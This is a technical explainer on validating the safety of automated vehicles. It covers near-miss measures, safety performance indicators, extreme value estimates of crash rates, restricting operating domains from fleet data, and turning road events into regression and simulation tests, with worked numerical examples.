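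Suppose a car is closing on a van at 8 metres per second with a gap of 10 metres, and in a second encounter at 20 metres per second with a gap of 25 metres. The time to collision is 1.25 seconds in both, but the second encounter is far worse. To avoid the van by braking, the car has to lose its closing speed v within the gap d, which takes a deceleration of v²/2d. That is 3.2 m/s² in the first encounter and 8 m/s² in the second. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, describes a "brake threat number", which is the required deceleration divided by the hardest braking the car can manage. If it is above 1, braking alone can't prevent the crash. For a car that can brake at 8 m/s², the brake threat number is 0.4 in the first encounter and 1.0 in the second.

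When paths cross, analysts often use post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. It can be calculated only after the encounter, so it is useful for a fleet's records but not for warning the car. Analysts can also predict how the outlines of both road users will move and find the earliest moment they would overlap. Salah and colleagues report that the simple formula can differ from this fuller calculation by about 20 per cent, even at times below 1.5 seconds. An error of that size could move the first encounter from 1.25 seconds to the threshold.

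All these measures depend on the car tracking other road users correctly. A car that never detects a cyclist won't calculate a time to collision with that cyclist. According to Salah and colleagues, tracking errors tend to cluster where two road users are working out who goes first, which is also where near misses happen.

### Other warning signs

Hard braking is easy to record because the only data needed is the car's own speed, but it can either prevent a crash or be a mistake. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an emergency-braking system that brakes for no reason, which is a hazard because the car behind may run into it. A company can also reduce its hard-braking count by making the software slower to brake, which might make the car more dangerous.

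Traffic-rule violations can reveal a fault even when nobody else is near. Unplanned stops and requests for remote help show where the software could not determine how to proceed. These stops and requests are common enough to count separately for each district or type of weather, but a car that drives cautiously will produce more of them than one that drives recklessly.

Companies can also count surprising objects, such as a sofa in the road, that the software can't match to anything it has learned. These counts give some indication of how much the designers have yet to encounter. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, puts the chance that the next object will be of a new kind at roughly the share of logged objects whose kind has appeared only once. If 50 of 10,000 logged objects were each the only one of its kind, that chance is about 0.5 per cent.

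### Linking a measurement to the safety case

A count of near misses is hard to act on without a threshold, and the threshold needs a justification. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to use safety performance indicators for this. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) count a measurement as an indicator only if it has a threshold and tests a particular claim in the safety case.

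By this definition, one camera's rate of missing 1 per cent of objects becomes an indicator only after engineers work out how many misses the car's other sensors can make up for. Smooth cornering is an indicator only if the safety case relies on it.

Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its cars miss no more than one stop sign in 100,000. In a month the fleet passes two million signs and misses 60, when the claim allows about 20. The claim is false, even if every junction was empty and nobody was hurt. The company can't dismiss the misses by citing a clean crash record, because it predicted few crashes partly on the assumption that the cars stop at signs. It has to repair the software, restrict the cars or find a sound safety argument that doesn't rely on the claim.

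A single event doesn't always refute a claim. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. Over that distance, a fleet exactly on budget has a 26 per cent chance of two or more incidents and a 2 per cent chance of four or more. An alarm set at two incidents would often be false, but raising it to four would let several incidents happen first. A monitor inside one car would not detect a breach of such a budget, because only the fleet's combined record can show it.

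Indicators can check only the claims that someone thought to make. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of safety case in which engineers also list "defeaters", the objections that would undermine each claim. Engineers could choose an indicator for each defeater, but they would still miss the objections nobody raised, so crash counts remain necessary. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, written for British regulators, recommends both leading indicators, which can give warning before any harm, and lagging ones, such as crashes.

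### Whether near misses predict crashes

Restricting cars because of near misses makes sense only if near misses and crashes are related. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, cite two tests of this, which are that the two should have similar causes and that where one is frequent, the other should be too. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, examined how often hard braking and crashes occur on the same roads.

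One study compared one month of hard-braking data from cars running Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Hard braking occurred on about 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did. In both states, segments with more hard braking had more crashes, and the relationship was statistically significant after controlling for road type, number of lanes, ramps and bends.

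The link between hard braking and crashes was also rather weak. The model's coefficient for the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with twice as much hard braking as a similar one would have about 17 per cent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 per cent more in California. California segments with a ramp had about 3.5 times as many crashes as similar segments without one. At one California freeway merge with more than 80 crashes in ten years, the hard-braking rate was over 70 times the state's freeway average. Using the California coefficient, that difference in braking would correspond to only 9 per cent more crashes after allowing for ramps.

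The study is reasonable evidence that hard braking helps identify dangerous roads. It can't show that a fleet becomes more dangerous when its hard braking doubles, because it compared roads, not versions of driving software, and the drivers were human. It also provides little evidence about temporary hazards such as roadworks, because the braking data came from September 2025 and most of the crashes happened in earlier years.

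There is no fixed ratio for converting near misses into crashes. The 100-Car study, which recorded everyday human driving for two years, had 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes, or about 11 near-crashes per crash (*An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022)). The larger SHRP 2 study had roughly 7,000 near-crashes and 2,000 crashes, or about 3.5 per crash (*Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024)). Both studies defined a near-crash as an event that required an evasive manoeuvre, so the difference may be largely due to how each study found its events and how minor a contact it counted as a crash.

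### Estimating the rate of crashes that have not happened

With extreme value theory, an analyst can estimate a crash rate from near misses without borrowing a ratio from another fleet. Civil engineers developed the approach to estimate, for example, how often the sea will rise above a wall of a given height when it has never yet done so. The analyst chooses a high threshold u, keeps only the events beyond it and fits a curve to how far beyond it they go. If u is high enough, the probability that one of these events also exceeds a higher level x is approximately

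(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ describes the typical size of the excess, and ξ describes how quickly extreme events become rarer. When ξ is zero, the expression becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ). If x is the brake threat number, braking can't prevent a crash once x exceeds 1.

Suppose a fleet records 100 events with a brake threat number above 0.5 in 100,000 miles, and the fitted curve has σ = 0.05 and ξ = 0. The chance that a given event has a threat number above 1 is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The estimated rate is therefore one unavoidable crash per 22 million miles, which is 220 times the distance the data covers.

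The weakness is that small errors in ξ greatly change the predicted crash rate. With only 100 events, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. If ξ is 0.1, the fleet should expect a crash about once in a million miles. If it is −0.1, the brake threat number can never exceed 1 and the predicted crash rate is zero. Yet the three curves predict 16, 14 and 11 events with a brake threat number above 0.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

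Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson tested the method on 250,000 kilometres of human driving in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*. They concluded that its estimates were reasonable compared with statistics for rear-end crashes. However, two ways of fitting the curve gave different results, and the one that used only the most extreme events made the drivers appear significantly better than average. Åsljung's explanation is that they were trained test drivers. This is plausible but hard to check, because an average American driver would expect only about half a police-reported crash in 250,000 kilometres.

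Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, found that a measure of how close the car came to an unavoidable crash gave more robust results than one based on the collision itself. This fits the two encounters with the van, which had the same time to collision but very different chances of ending in a crash. The threshold u is difficult to choose because the curve fits badly if u is too low, and few events remain if it is too high. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, combined several criteria to choose u for field data from Volvo cars.

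Collision estimates for automated vehicles can look implausibly high. In *Evaluating the safety of autonomous vehicle–pedestrian interactions*, Alozi and Hussein (2022) predicted 2.3 to 3.7 collisions with pedestrians per million kilometres, or 3.7 to 6.0 per million miles. Waymo's rate for all injury crashes is 0.67 per million miles. The vehicles may differ, and some contacts with pedestrians cause no injury, but the gap is large enough that such forecasts are a poor basis for widening operating limits. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed many ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it.

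### Crashes without near misses

Extrapolation works only if crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. Some faults produce crashes with almost no near misses beforehand. The fleet that missed 60 stop signs in a month might keep generous distances from every vehicle it detects. If crossing traffic is close enough for a crash at one missed sign in 500, the fleet will have a crash about every eight months. At nearly all the other missed signs, the junction is empty, so there is no time to collision to record, and the car doesn't brake because it hasn't detected the sign.

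A curve fitted to this fleet's braking margins would predict too few crashes. A log of rule violations would contain about 500 warnings for each crash. Wide margins are good evidence that a car judges gaps well, but very weak evidence that it obeys signs or recognises unusual objects.

### From a signal to a restriction

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires companies to monitor their systems after release but, as Åsljung points out, doesn't specify how to do this efficiently. AVSC (2023), an industry best-practice guide, recommends using fleet data to check a company's pre-release assumptions about risk. Neither step determines which restriction the company should choose.

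Suppose an operator claims in its safety case that its robotaxi fleet has fewer than 20 near misses with pedestrians per million miles in every condition where it operates. In one quarter the fleet drives 5 million miles and records 70 near misses. These figures are invented.

| Condition | Miles | Near misses | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 3,000,000 | 30 | 10 |
| Dry, night | 1,500,000 | 18 | 12 |
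| Rain, day | 300,000 | 4 | 13 |
| Rain, night, roads up to 30 mph | 150,000 | 3 | 20 |
| Rain, night, faster roads | 50,000 | 15 | 300 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 70 | 14 |

As in the fog example, the overall rate looks good, but the rate on fast roads on rainy nights is 15 times the threshold.

On the slower roads on rainy nights, three events are compatible with a true rate between about 4 and 58 per million miles, so there is no good reason to restrict those roads yet. On the faster roads the range is about 170 to 500, all of it far above the threshold.

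An analyst who tries enough groupings will also find one that looks bad by chance. If 100 groups each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about five will produce one. Chance can't explain the result here, because the fleet had 15 near misses on those roads, compared with the 0.6 expected at the rate for dry nights.

The company can act before the quarter ends. If the near misses occur at a steady rate, the third will come in less than three weeks, after about 10,000 miles on fast roads on rainy nights. At the dry-night rate, the chance of three or more near misses in that distance is about 1 in 4,000. A result that unlikely would justify a temporary restriction while engineers investigate.

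To compare possible restrictions, suppose there is one injury crash for every ten near misses on these fast, wet roads at night, or 1.5 injury crashes a quarter. Elsewhere, the fleet has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers take over every mile the fleet gives up, and they have 10 injury crashes per million miles on fast, wet roads at night and 4 elsewhere.

| Restriction | Fleet miles given up | Fleet near misses avoided | Change in injury crashes per quarter |
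|---|---|---|---|
| No driving at night | 34% | 36 | +4.6 |
| No driving in rain | 10% | 22 | +0.5 |
| No driving in rain at night | 4% | 18 | −0.5 |
| No roads above 30 mph in rain at night | 1% | 15 | −1.0 |
| Close one road where 5 near misses happened | 0.2% | 5 | −0.4 |

Stopping all night service avoids the most near misses but causes between four and five extra injury crashes, because human drivers then cover 1.65 million miles that the cars were driving well. There would be fewer extra crashes if some passengers stayed at home or took a train instead. Closing a single road does too little, because the fleet would still have 10 near misses in the remaining 40,000 miles on fast roads on rainy nights, a rate of 250 per million miles. The ratio of crashes to near misses is the least certain number in the calculation, and a company would have to try several values before relying on the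 result.

The restriction that is best in theory may be hard to enforce. Speed limits are on the map and the time of sunset is known, but rain can start when a car is already on a fast road. The company could keep its cars off those roads at night whenever rain is forecast within the hour. If half of these forecasts were wrong, the fleet would give up another 50,000 miles of dry driving, and the reduction in crashes would fall from 1.0 to about 0.8. The underlying problem may be that the car detects pedestrians poorly against reflections on a wet road. A limit based on how well it detects them would be even narrower, but also harder to enforce.

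A company could also keep using the roads but make its cars drive more slowly. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a modest reduction in speed can shorten it a lot. However, a slow car on a fast road may be a hazard to the traffic behind it.

### Deciding when to lift the restriction

When imposing a restriction, it is best to decide what evidence would justify lifting it, before there is pressure to do so. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 20 near misses per million miles takes 150,000 miles without one. On these roads, normal service takes nine months to accumulate that many miles on rainy nights. But a successfully repaired car with the dry-night rate of 12 per million would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one near miss over that distance, so a rule that allowed none would usually keep the restriction in place after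 a successful repair.

A shorter trial can support only a weaker claim. For example, 10,000 miles without a near miss would show the rate is probably below the old 300 per million. That might justify reopening a few roads to a few cars, with a limit on near misses beyond which the company closes the roads again. While the roads are closed to driverless cars, the company has to collect these miles with safety drivers. It also needs tests of the repaired software to support the rest of the case for reopening.

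Åsljung proposes a monitor that automates the decision to stop a driving function. It repeatedly estimates the collision rate from near misses and uses a statistical test designed for data that arrive over time. In a simulation of adaptive cruise control responding to other cars cutting in, the monitor stopped unsafe software much sooner than a method that counted collisions. The monitor stops the whole function, so engineers would still have to find out whether a narrower restriction would be enough.

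### Drawing the boundary from data

In the rainy-night example, someone chose the categories by hand. Christensen and colleagues instead calculate the boundary of an operational design domain (ODD) from recorded conditions. Each recorded set of conditions that belongs in the domain becomes a point, and the algorithm assigns it an influence that is 1 at the point itself and falls towards zero with distance. For a new set of conditions x, the combined score is

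α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − αₙ(x)),

where each αᵢ(x) is the influence of one recorded point. The new conditions count as inside if the score reaches a threshold. If conditions already known to be unsuitable score too highly, the algorithm shrinks the influence of the points responsible until those conditions fall outside.

A boundary built around the recorded data points can exclude untested combinations of conditions that separate ranges would allow. For example, if a fleet has driven in heavy rain at 20 miles per hour and on dry roads at 60, separate ranges for rain and speed would also allow heavy rain at 60.

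The threshold depends on how often the company is willing to exclude suitable conditions by mistake. With a limit of 1 per cent, a service offering 10,000 trips a day could wrongly refuse about 100 of them. The shape of the boundary doesn't depend on how often vehicles visited each point, so one trip in fog counts as much as a thousand. The company still needs event rates to decide which points belong inside the boundary.

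*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses decision trees to refine the limits of an automated valet-parking system from simulated drives. A decision tree splits the data at successive values, such as a speed or a level of lighting, to separate safe from unsafe cases. The resulting rules are easy to read, so their faults are easy to find. One published rule excludes speeds above about 44 kilometres per hour, while another allows speeds above 57 in the same lighting, fog and sun angle, provided the rain isn't too heavy. Engineers would have to resolve such contradictions before using the rules to restrict a car.

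### Detecting that a car has left its limits

Some limits are easy for a car to monitor. Åsljung describes lane-keeping systems that drive only below 60 kilometres per hour and hand control back to the driver when they are about to leave their permitted conditions. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes to a stop in its lane and turns on its hazard lights. A driverless taxi can't hand control to a driver, so it needs enough warning to choose another route or find a safe place to stop.

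Weather is harder to monitor because its effect on the car depends on other conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose a monitor that combines live measurements of lighting, fog and similar conditions with engineers' knowledge of the object detector's weaknesses. It estimates how likely the detector is to be working correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is. A company could require the car to slow down or stop when the estimated likelihood falls too low.

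A monitor on the car may fail together with the system it checks. If a car uses the same camera to measure fog and to find pedestrians, a dirty lens could affect both. Weather stations and reports from other cars provide a partly independent check, and they let the company redirect cars that haven't yet reached the fog.

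## Turning events met in operation into tests

A company can take its cars off fast, wet roads within hours of a warning, but it usually has to repair the software and test the repair before letting them return. To test it, engineers turn the recording of what went wrong into a scenario, vary it, and run it in a simulator or on a test track. They then keep the scenario in the regression suite, the set of tests that every later version of the software must pass.

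The slow van from the previous section can also illustrate a cut-in, with invented figures. The van crosses into a driverless car's lane 10 metres ahead, travelling 8 metres per second slower than the car. The software predicts that the van will straighten up and waits 0.6 seconds before braking, during which the gap shrinks by 4.8 metres. The car then brakes at 8 m/s², and the gap shrinks by another 4 metres before the car slows to the van's speed, leaving 1.2 metres between them.

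### From a recording to a scenario

The time to collision is 1.25 seconds, below the common threshold of 1.5, so the car saves the recording and uploads it. However, one engineer told Song and colleagues that complete vehicle logs were hard to obtain, because staff sometimes had to transfer them by hand or retrieve them remotely from cars in other regions. Restrictions on moving data across borders can also force a company to keep local data centres.

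Next, people or software label the recording, marking what each object was, where the lanes ran and when the van crossed the line. If the label puts the crossing even 0.2 seconds too late, the car seems to have waited only 0.4 seconds instead of 0.6, and the fault looks milder than it was.

Engineers then reconstruct the road and the vehicles' movements in a simulator. Positions and speeds are probably enough to reproduce this fault, because the car detected the van but predicted its movement incorrectly. If the car had failed to detect the van, engineers would have to recreate what the cameras and other sensors received, including glare and reflections, which is much harder.

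So far the reconstruction covers one event. To get a more general test, engineers describe the event at several levels, which Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, set out. A functional scenario is a plain sentence, such as "a slower vehicle cuts in ahead of the car". An abstract scenario puts that sentence into a form that software can read. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, and a concrete scenario picks one value from each range. For the van, the last two might look like this:

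| Parameter | Recorded value | Range to test |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed when the van crosses the line | 8 m/s | 0–12 m/s |
| Gap at that moment | 10 m | 2–40 m |
| Hardest braking the road surface allows | 8 m/s² | 4–8 m/s² |
| Distance to the car behind | 15 m | 5–50 m, or no car |

Choosing the parameters means guessing which details of the event mattered. If the software misjudged the van's direction because of a ladder on its roof, none of the four parameters captures the cause. The software could then pass every variation and still have the fault.

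### Varying the event

Suppose engineers repair the software so that it brakes after 0.2 seconds instead of 0.6. If the van keeps a steady speed, the car avoids it by braking only when the gap is larger than

closing speed × delay + closing speed² ÷ (2 × braking).

On a dry road, this gives the smallest gap at which each version avoids a crash:

| Closing speed | Original software | Repaired software | Braking with no delay |
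|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 3.4 m | 1.8 m | 1.0 m |
| 8 m/s | 8.8 m | 5.6 m | 4.0 m |
| 12 m/s | 16.2 m | 11.4 m | 9.0 m |

The variations are more informative than the original event. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the original software would have needed 11.2 metres, so the same cut-in would have ended in a crash. The repaired software needs 8.0 metres. At a closing speed of 12 m/s and a gap of 8 metres, no software could avoid the van by braking alone, so we can learn little about the repair from a failure there.

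The tests should also include vans that drift over the line and return to their own lane. Otherwise, software that brakes hard whenever a wheel touches the line could pass every test, even though such braking would endanger the traffic behind.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used field data to choose their cut-in tests. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public set of traffic recordings and described each by its gap and relative speed. They sorted the possible cases into five bands by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with how hard human drivers braked. The highest band they tested required harder braking than in 99 per cent of the human cases. They left out cases that needed almost no response and cases where no driver could have avoided a collision. This produced 36 tests,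 with more of them in the hard bands. They ran each test three times because driving software does not always respond the same way.

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving system (ADS), and it passed all 36 cases. If the cases had been a random sample of cut-ins, this would only support a failure rate below about 8 per cent. They claim more because they assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. In the companion paper on method, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), they narrow the range of "similar" cases as the cases get harder.

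That assumption is reasonable for braking distances, which change smoothly, but much less so for software bugs. In another of their tests, Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout only when another vehicle was in one particular position relative to the Autoware vehicle. Tests with the other vehicle on either side of that position would have passed. Autoware's developers fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.

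A few of the variations can go on to a test track, where real brakes and sensors replace simulated ones. Liu and colleagues tried this with a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software. They mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. The Tesla passed five tests with a vehicle turning left across its path and five with a child crossing the road. Liu and colleagues meant this as a demonstration, and ten passes would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in four.

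### Replaying the event with different software

In counterfactual simulation, engineers replay a recorded event with one thing changed. Here they use the repaired software to see whether the car keeps a safer distance from the van. The car brakes 0.4 seconds earlier and stays 4.4 metres away.

The weak point of the simulation is how it models other road users. The repaired car brakes 0.4 seconds sooner than it did in the recording, which leaves it 3.2 metres further back. Suppose the car behind came within 2 metres of it in the recording. If the simulator moves that car along its recorded path, the two collide, although a real driver would have seen the brake lights sooner and probably stopped in time. If the simulator instead gives the driver behind perfect reactions, it never produces a rear-end crash, even in cases where earlier braking would cause one.

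Engineers therefore need a model of how people react, including people who are not paying attention. In its Phoenix study, Waymo used models that gave one fixed response to each situation. Repeating the replay with many plausible reaction times and reporting how often a collision followed would be a better test, but the result would still depend on how common slow reactions are. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of rare and difficult driving situations and lists the behaviour of simulated road users among the limitations.

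The recording also becomes less useful as the replay goes on. In the first second, the van would probably have done the same thing whatever the car did. Ten seconds later, the car's changed behaviour may have affected the positions of most nearby vehicles. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that even simulators that model other drivers' reactions have trouble with long periods, and that many recent ones cover only about eight seconds.

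TeraSim is an open-source traffic simulator from the University of Michigan in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car under test. In one run, a vehicle cut in front of a car driven by Autoware, which braked to a stop. The other vehicle drove away, Autoware accelerated very slowly, and the driver behind ran into the Autoware car. The 36 cut-in tests could not have shown this, because each was defined by only two vehicles and the one cutting in did not react. However, Autoware's response to the cut-in fell into the most cautious of five categories in 79 per cent of the runs of those tests, which was a warning sign.

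### Checking a simulator against the road

A pass in simulation is only as reliable as the simulator. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) argue that test results belong in a safety case only if the developer has validated the tools that produced them, from the scenario database to the models of sensors and people.

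Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether failure rates are the same in simulation and on the road. In their hypothetical example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The developer wants 95 per cent confidence that the two rates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but the data support only 83 per cent confidence. After engineers improve the simulator, the car has 58 near misses in 2,000 simulated scenarios, which is just enough to meet the requirement.

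The developer then runs 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimates the near-miss rate at 2.8 per cent, with an interval of 2.7 to 3.0. This narrow interval describes the rate in the simulator. The road sample alone is compatible with a rate from about 1.8 to 5.0 per cent, and more simulation cannot remove that uncertainty.

This check is also weakest for serious crashes, the events that matter most. Five hundred road scenarios will almost certainly contain none, so a simulator that never produces one would show the same rate. Equal rates can also hide different failures. For example, the near misses on the road might involve vans, while those in the simulator involve cyclists. Zhao and colleagues accept both points and want developers to add evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models.

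Liu and colleagues checked their simulated traffic against police records. Human drivers in Michigan had 3.00 crashes per million miles, and the simulated drivers had 2.93. The mix of crash types was also close to that of a nearby city. However, the method adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes match real statistics, so the agreement mainly shows that the adjustment worked. A stronger check would be to predict crashes in a city whose records the modellers had not used.

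Crash totals also don't show whether individual simulated drivers take risks realistically. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that a formula with only one or two parameters fits the rare, risky end of driving behaviour in data from several continents, for both human and automated drivers. A modeller could check simulated drivers against the same curve.

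### What developers do

Practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed at nine companies described testing against scenarios as widely used. They took the scenarios from regulations, expert knowledge, recorded driving and software that generates new cases. Some replayed driving logs directly, while others reconstructed or extended them.

Nearly all of them moved the software through increasingly realistic stages. Engineers start with a model of the system, then test the actual software, then connect it to the car's hardware, and finally use a whole vehicle. They often return to an earlier stage when the software changes. The later stages can reveal faults unrelated to traffic. One engineer said that a trained model may behave differently after colleagues compress it to run on the car's computer. A repair for the van could therefore pass in the simulator but respond too slowly in the vehicle.

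Song and colleagues identified 13 problems that reduce confidence in the results. Some critical failures appear only occasionally and nobody can reproduce them, so they never become reliable tests. Generated scenarios may be unrealistic. The practitioners described ways to add scenarios, but none reported an established method for deciding when a collection covers enough.

Song and colleagues also present a complete loop in which failures on the road lead to new regression tests. They assembled it from separate interviews, and nobody has yet evaluated it as a whole in an industrial project. They interviewed only nine people, seven of whom came through the researchers' own contacts. The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but they can't show how common the problems are.

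### Sharing scenarios between companies

One company's cars may meet a dangerous cut-in that another's have not. Safety Pool, StreetWise, ADScene and Scenario.center are databases of such situations, kept by different organisations. Each usually covers a limited area and has its own format, so a developer cannot easily search them together.

SUNRISE, an EU-funded research project, developed a "federation layer" to deal with this. Each database keeps its own structure but connects to a common interface, so a developer can search all of them from one place. For the van, the developer might search for cut-ins on wet city streets and get cases from several countries. According to Op den Camp and de Gelder, a follow-up project called SYNERGIES is adding measures of how well the results cover an operational design domain (ODD) and a record of each search so that others can repeat it.

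Op den Camp and de Gelder also want to use such databases to estimate risk. For each scenario, they multiply how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and the harm the crash would do, then add up the results. This requires data from continuous everyday driving, because a database built from accident reports can supply realistic crashes but can't by itself show how often the same situation ended safely. Mixing the two kinds of source in one search may improve the set of tests but make the risk estimate less accurate.

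### Making rare events common in simulation

Even in a realistic simulator, most of the driving is uneventful. Rare-event methods make dangerous behaviour more frequent and then correct for the change. Suppose a driver in real traffic makes a dangerous cut-in once in 10,000 encounters. The simulator raises this to one in ten, which is a thousand times too often, so each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 2,000 simulated encounters produce 20 crashes, the estimated rate is

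20 × 0.001 ÷ 2,000 = 1 in 100,000 encounters.

Without altering the traffic, engineers would need an average of 2 million encounters to see 20 crashes. In general, they weight each simulated run by its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. For a chain of unlikely actions, such as a cut-in followed by an inattentive driver behind, they multiply the weights of the individual actions.

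TeraSim uses field data to set the real probabilities, and a learning algorithm to decide when to make other road users behave dangerously. Sun and colleagues say this makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They ran Autoware's planning software for about 6,000 simulated trips and estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times their figure for human drivers. Several of the same researchers took part in the October 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, which estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles from about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town.

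Autoware is an open research platform, so these figures don't apply to commercial fleets. The researchers also gave the software the exact positions of all surrounding objects, so the estimates leave out every crash caused by failing to see something. But rates this high are easy to check. If a supervised test car drives 150 miles a day in similar traffic, its safety driver should have to prevent a crash every two or three days. If that doesn't happen, the simulator is probably too harsh.

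The runs also revealed faults. In roundabouts, Autoware didn't slow for an aggressive driver about to enter until that driver was already in its path, much like the car that waited for the van. It also stopped in the middle of a left turn for a vehicle facing a red light, because its predictions ignored traffic signals, a limitation already listed in its manual.

In the Michigan work, simulated drivers mostly cause crashes by failing to notice a neighbouring vehicle for a while, at frequencies based on studies of human error. The simulation cannot raise the probability of an event that nobody has modelled, such as a mattress falling off a truck.

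### Why a pass rate is not a failure rate

Engineers choose most scenarios in a regression suite because they are difficult or because an earlier version failed them. The share that a car fails therefore has no direct connection with how often it fails on the road. To get a failure rate, they have to weight each group of scenarios by how common it is in real driving. Here is an invented set of 1,000 cut-in tests:

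| Type of cut-in | Share of cut-ins on the road | Tests | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 100 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.9% | 300 | 3 |
| Very hard | 0.1% | 600 | 60 |

The car failed 6.3 per cent of the tests. The weighted estimate is 0.99 × 0 + 0.009 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.00019, or about one failure in 5,300 cut-ins.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the easy cases. By the rule of three, 100 tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3 per cent. Easy cut-ins are so common that the true overall rate could therefore be as high as about one in 34. The company would need nearly 16,000 easy tests without a failure to bring the possible contribution of easy cut-ins down to that of the other two groups.

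A car that handles hard cases may still crash in easy ones, so testing needs to cover both. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo covered both by testing specific scenarios against its requirements and separately running large simulated deployments to measure overall performance.

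Testing difficult scenarios is not always the best way to find faults. Suppose a fault causes a failure in 1 per cent of one type of situation. If engineers divide 10,000 tests equally among 100 types, this type gets 100 tests, which gives a 63 per cent chance of finding the fault. A random sample of 10,000 situations met on the road would almost certainly miss the fault if this type made up one in 10,000 of them, since it would appear about once, but would almost certainly find it if the type made up a fifth, since it would appear about 2,000 times. Zhao and colleagues show algebraically that neither equal division nor random sampling is always better.

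The faults also differ in how much they matter. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing a hundred of these may improve safety less than repairing one that causes a failure every five years. In a fleet of 5,000 cars, though, even a 5,000-year fault would cause a failure about once a year.

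A test suite built from field events also becomes weighted towards past failures. Every entry is a failure that engineers have since repaired, so the pass rate tends to rise whether or not the car is improving at anything else. A pass on the van scenario shows that this version handles this cut-in and the variations tested. Some repairs that companies thought sufficient have failed on the road. One remedy is to withhold some recorded events from the engineers who write the repairs. Another is to randomise the traffic on every run, as Liu and colleagues do, so that developers can't tune the software to a fixed set of cases.

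### Estimating what the fleet has not met

No test suite can include a kind of event that nobody has seen, but the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, gives some idea of how often such events will occur. The same estimate applies to surprising objects in the road. *STADS* (2018) uses it to estimate the chance that the next test of a program will reveal a new kind of behaviour, as an ecologist might estimate the chance of finding a new species.

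Suppose a fleet logs 200 surprising events in a million miles, and engineers sort them into 65 kinds:

| Times each kind occurred | Number of kinds | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 30 | 30 |
| Twice | 15 | 30 |
| Three or more | 20 | 140 |

Thirty of the 200 unexpected events were the only one of their kind, so the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15 per cent. The fleet has one such event every 5,000 miles, so it should meet a new kind about every 33,000 miles. If engineers fixed all 65 known kinds perfectly, about 15 per cent of the events would remain.

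*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the error for the least favourable mix of kinds of event. With 200 events, the error is typically about 6 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 10 or 20 per cent.

Engineers may not understand a kind of surprise well enough to repair it properly if it has occurred only once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to include kinds with fewer than a chosen minimum number of examples. In the same log, the kinds that occurred once should account for about 2 × 15/200, or another 15 per cent, of future surprises. If engineers want at least two examples before they trust a repair, about 30 per cent of future surprises should be of kinds with too few examples.

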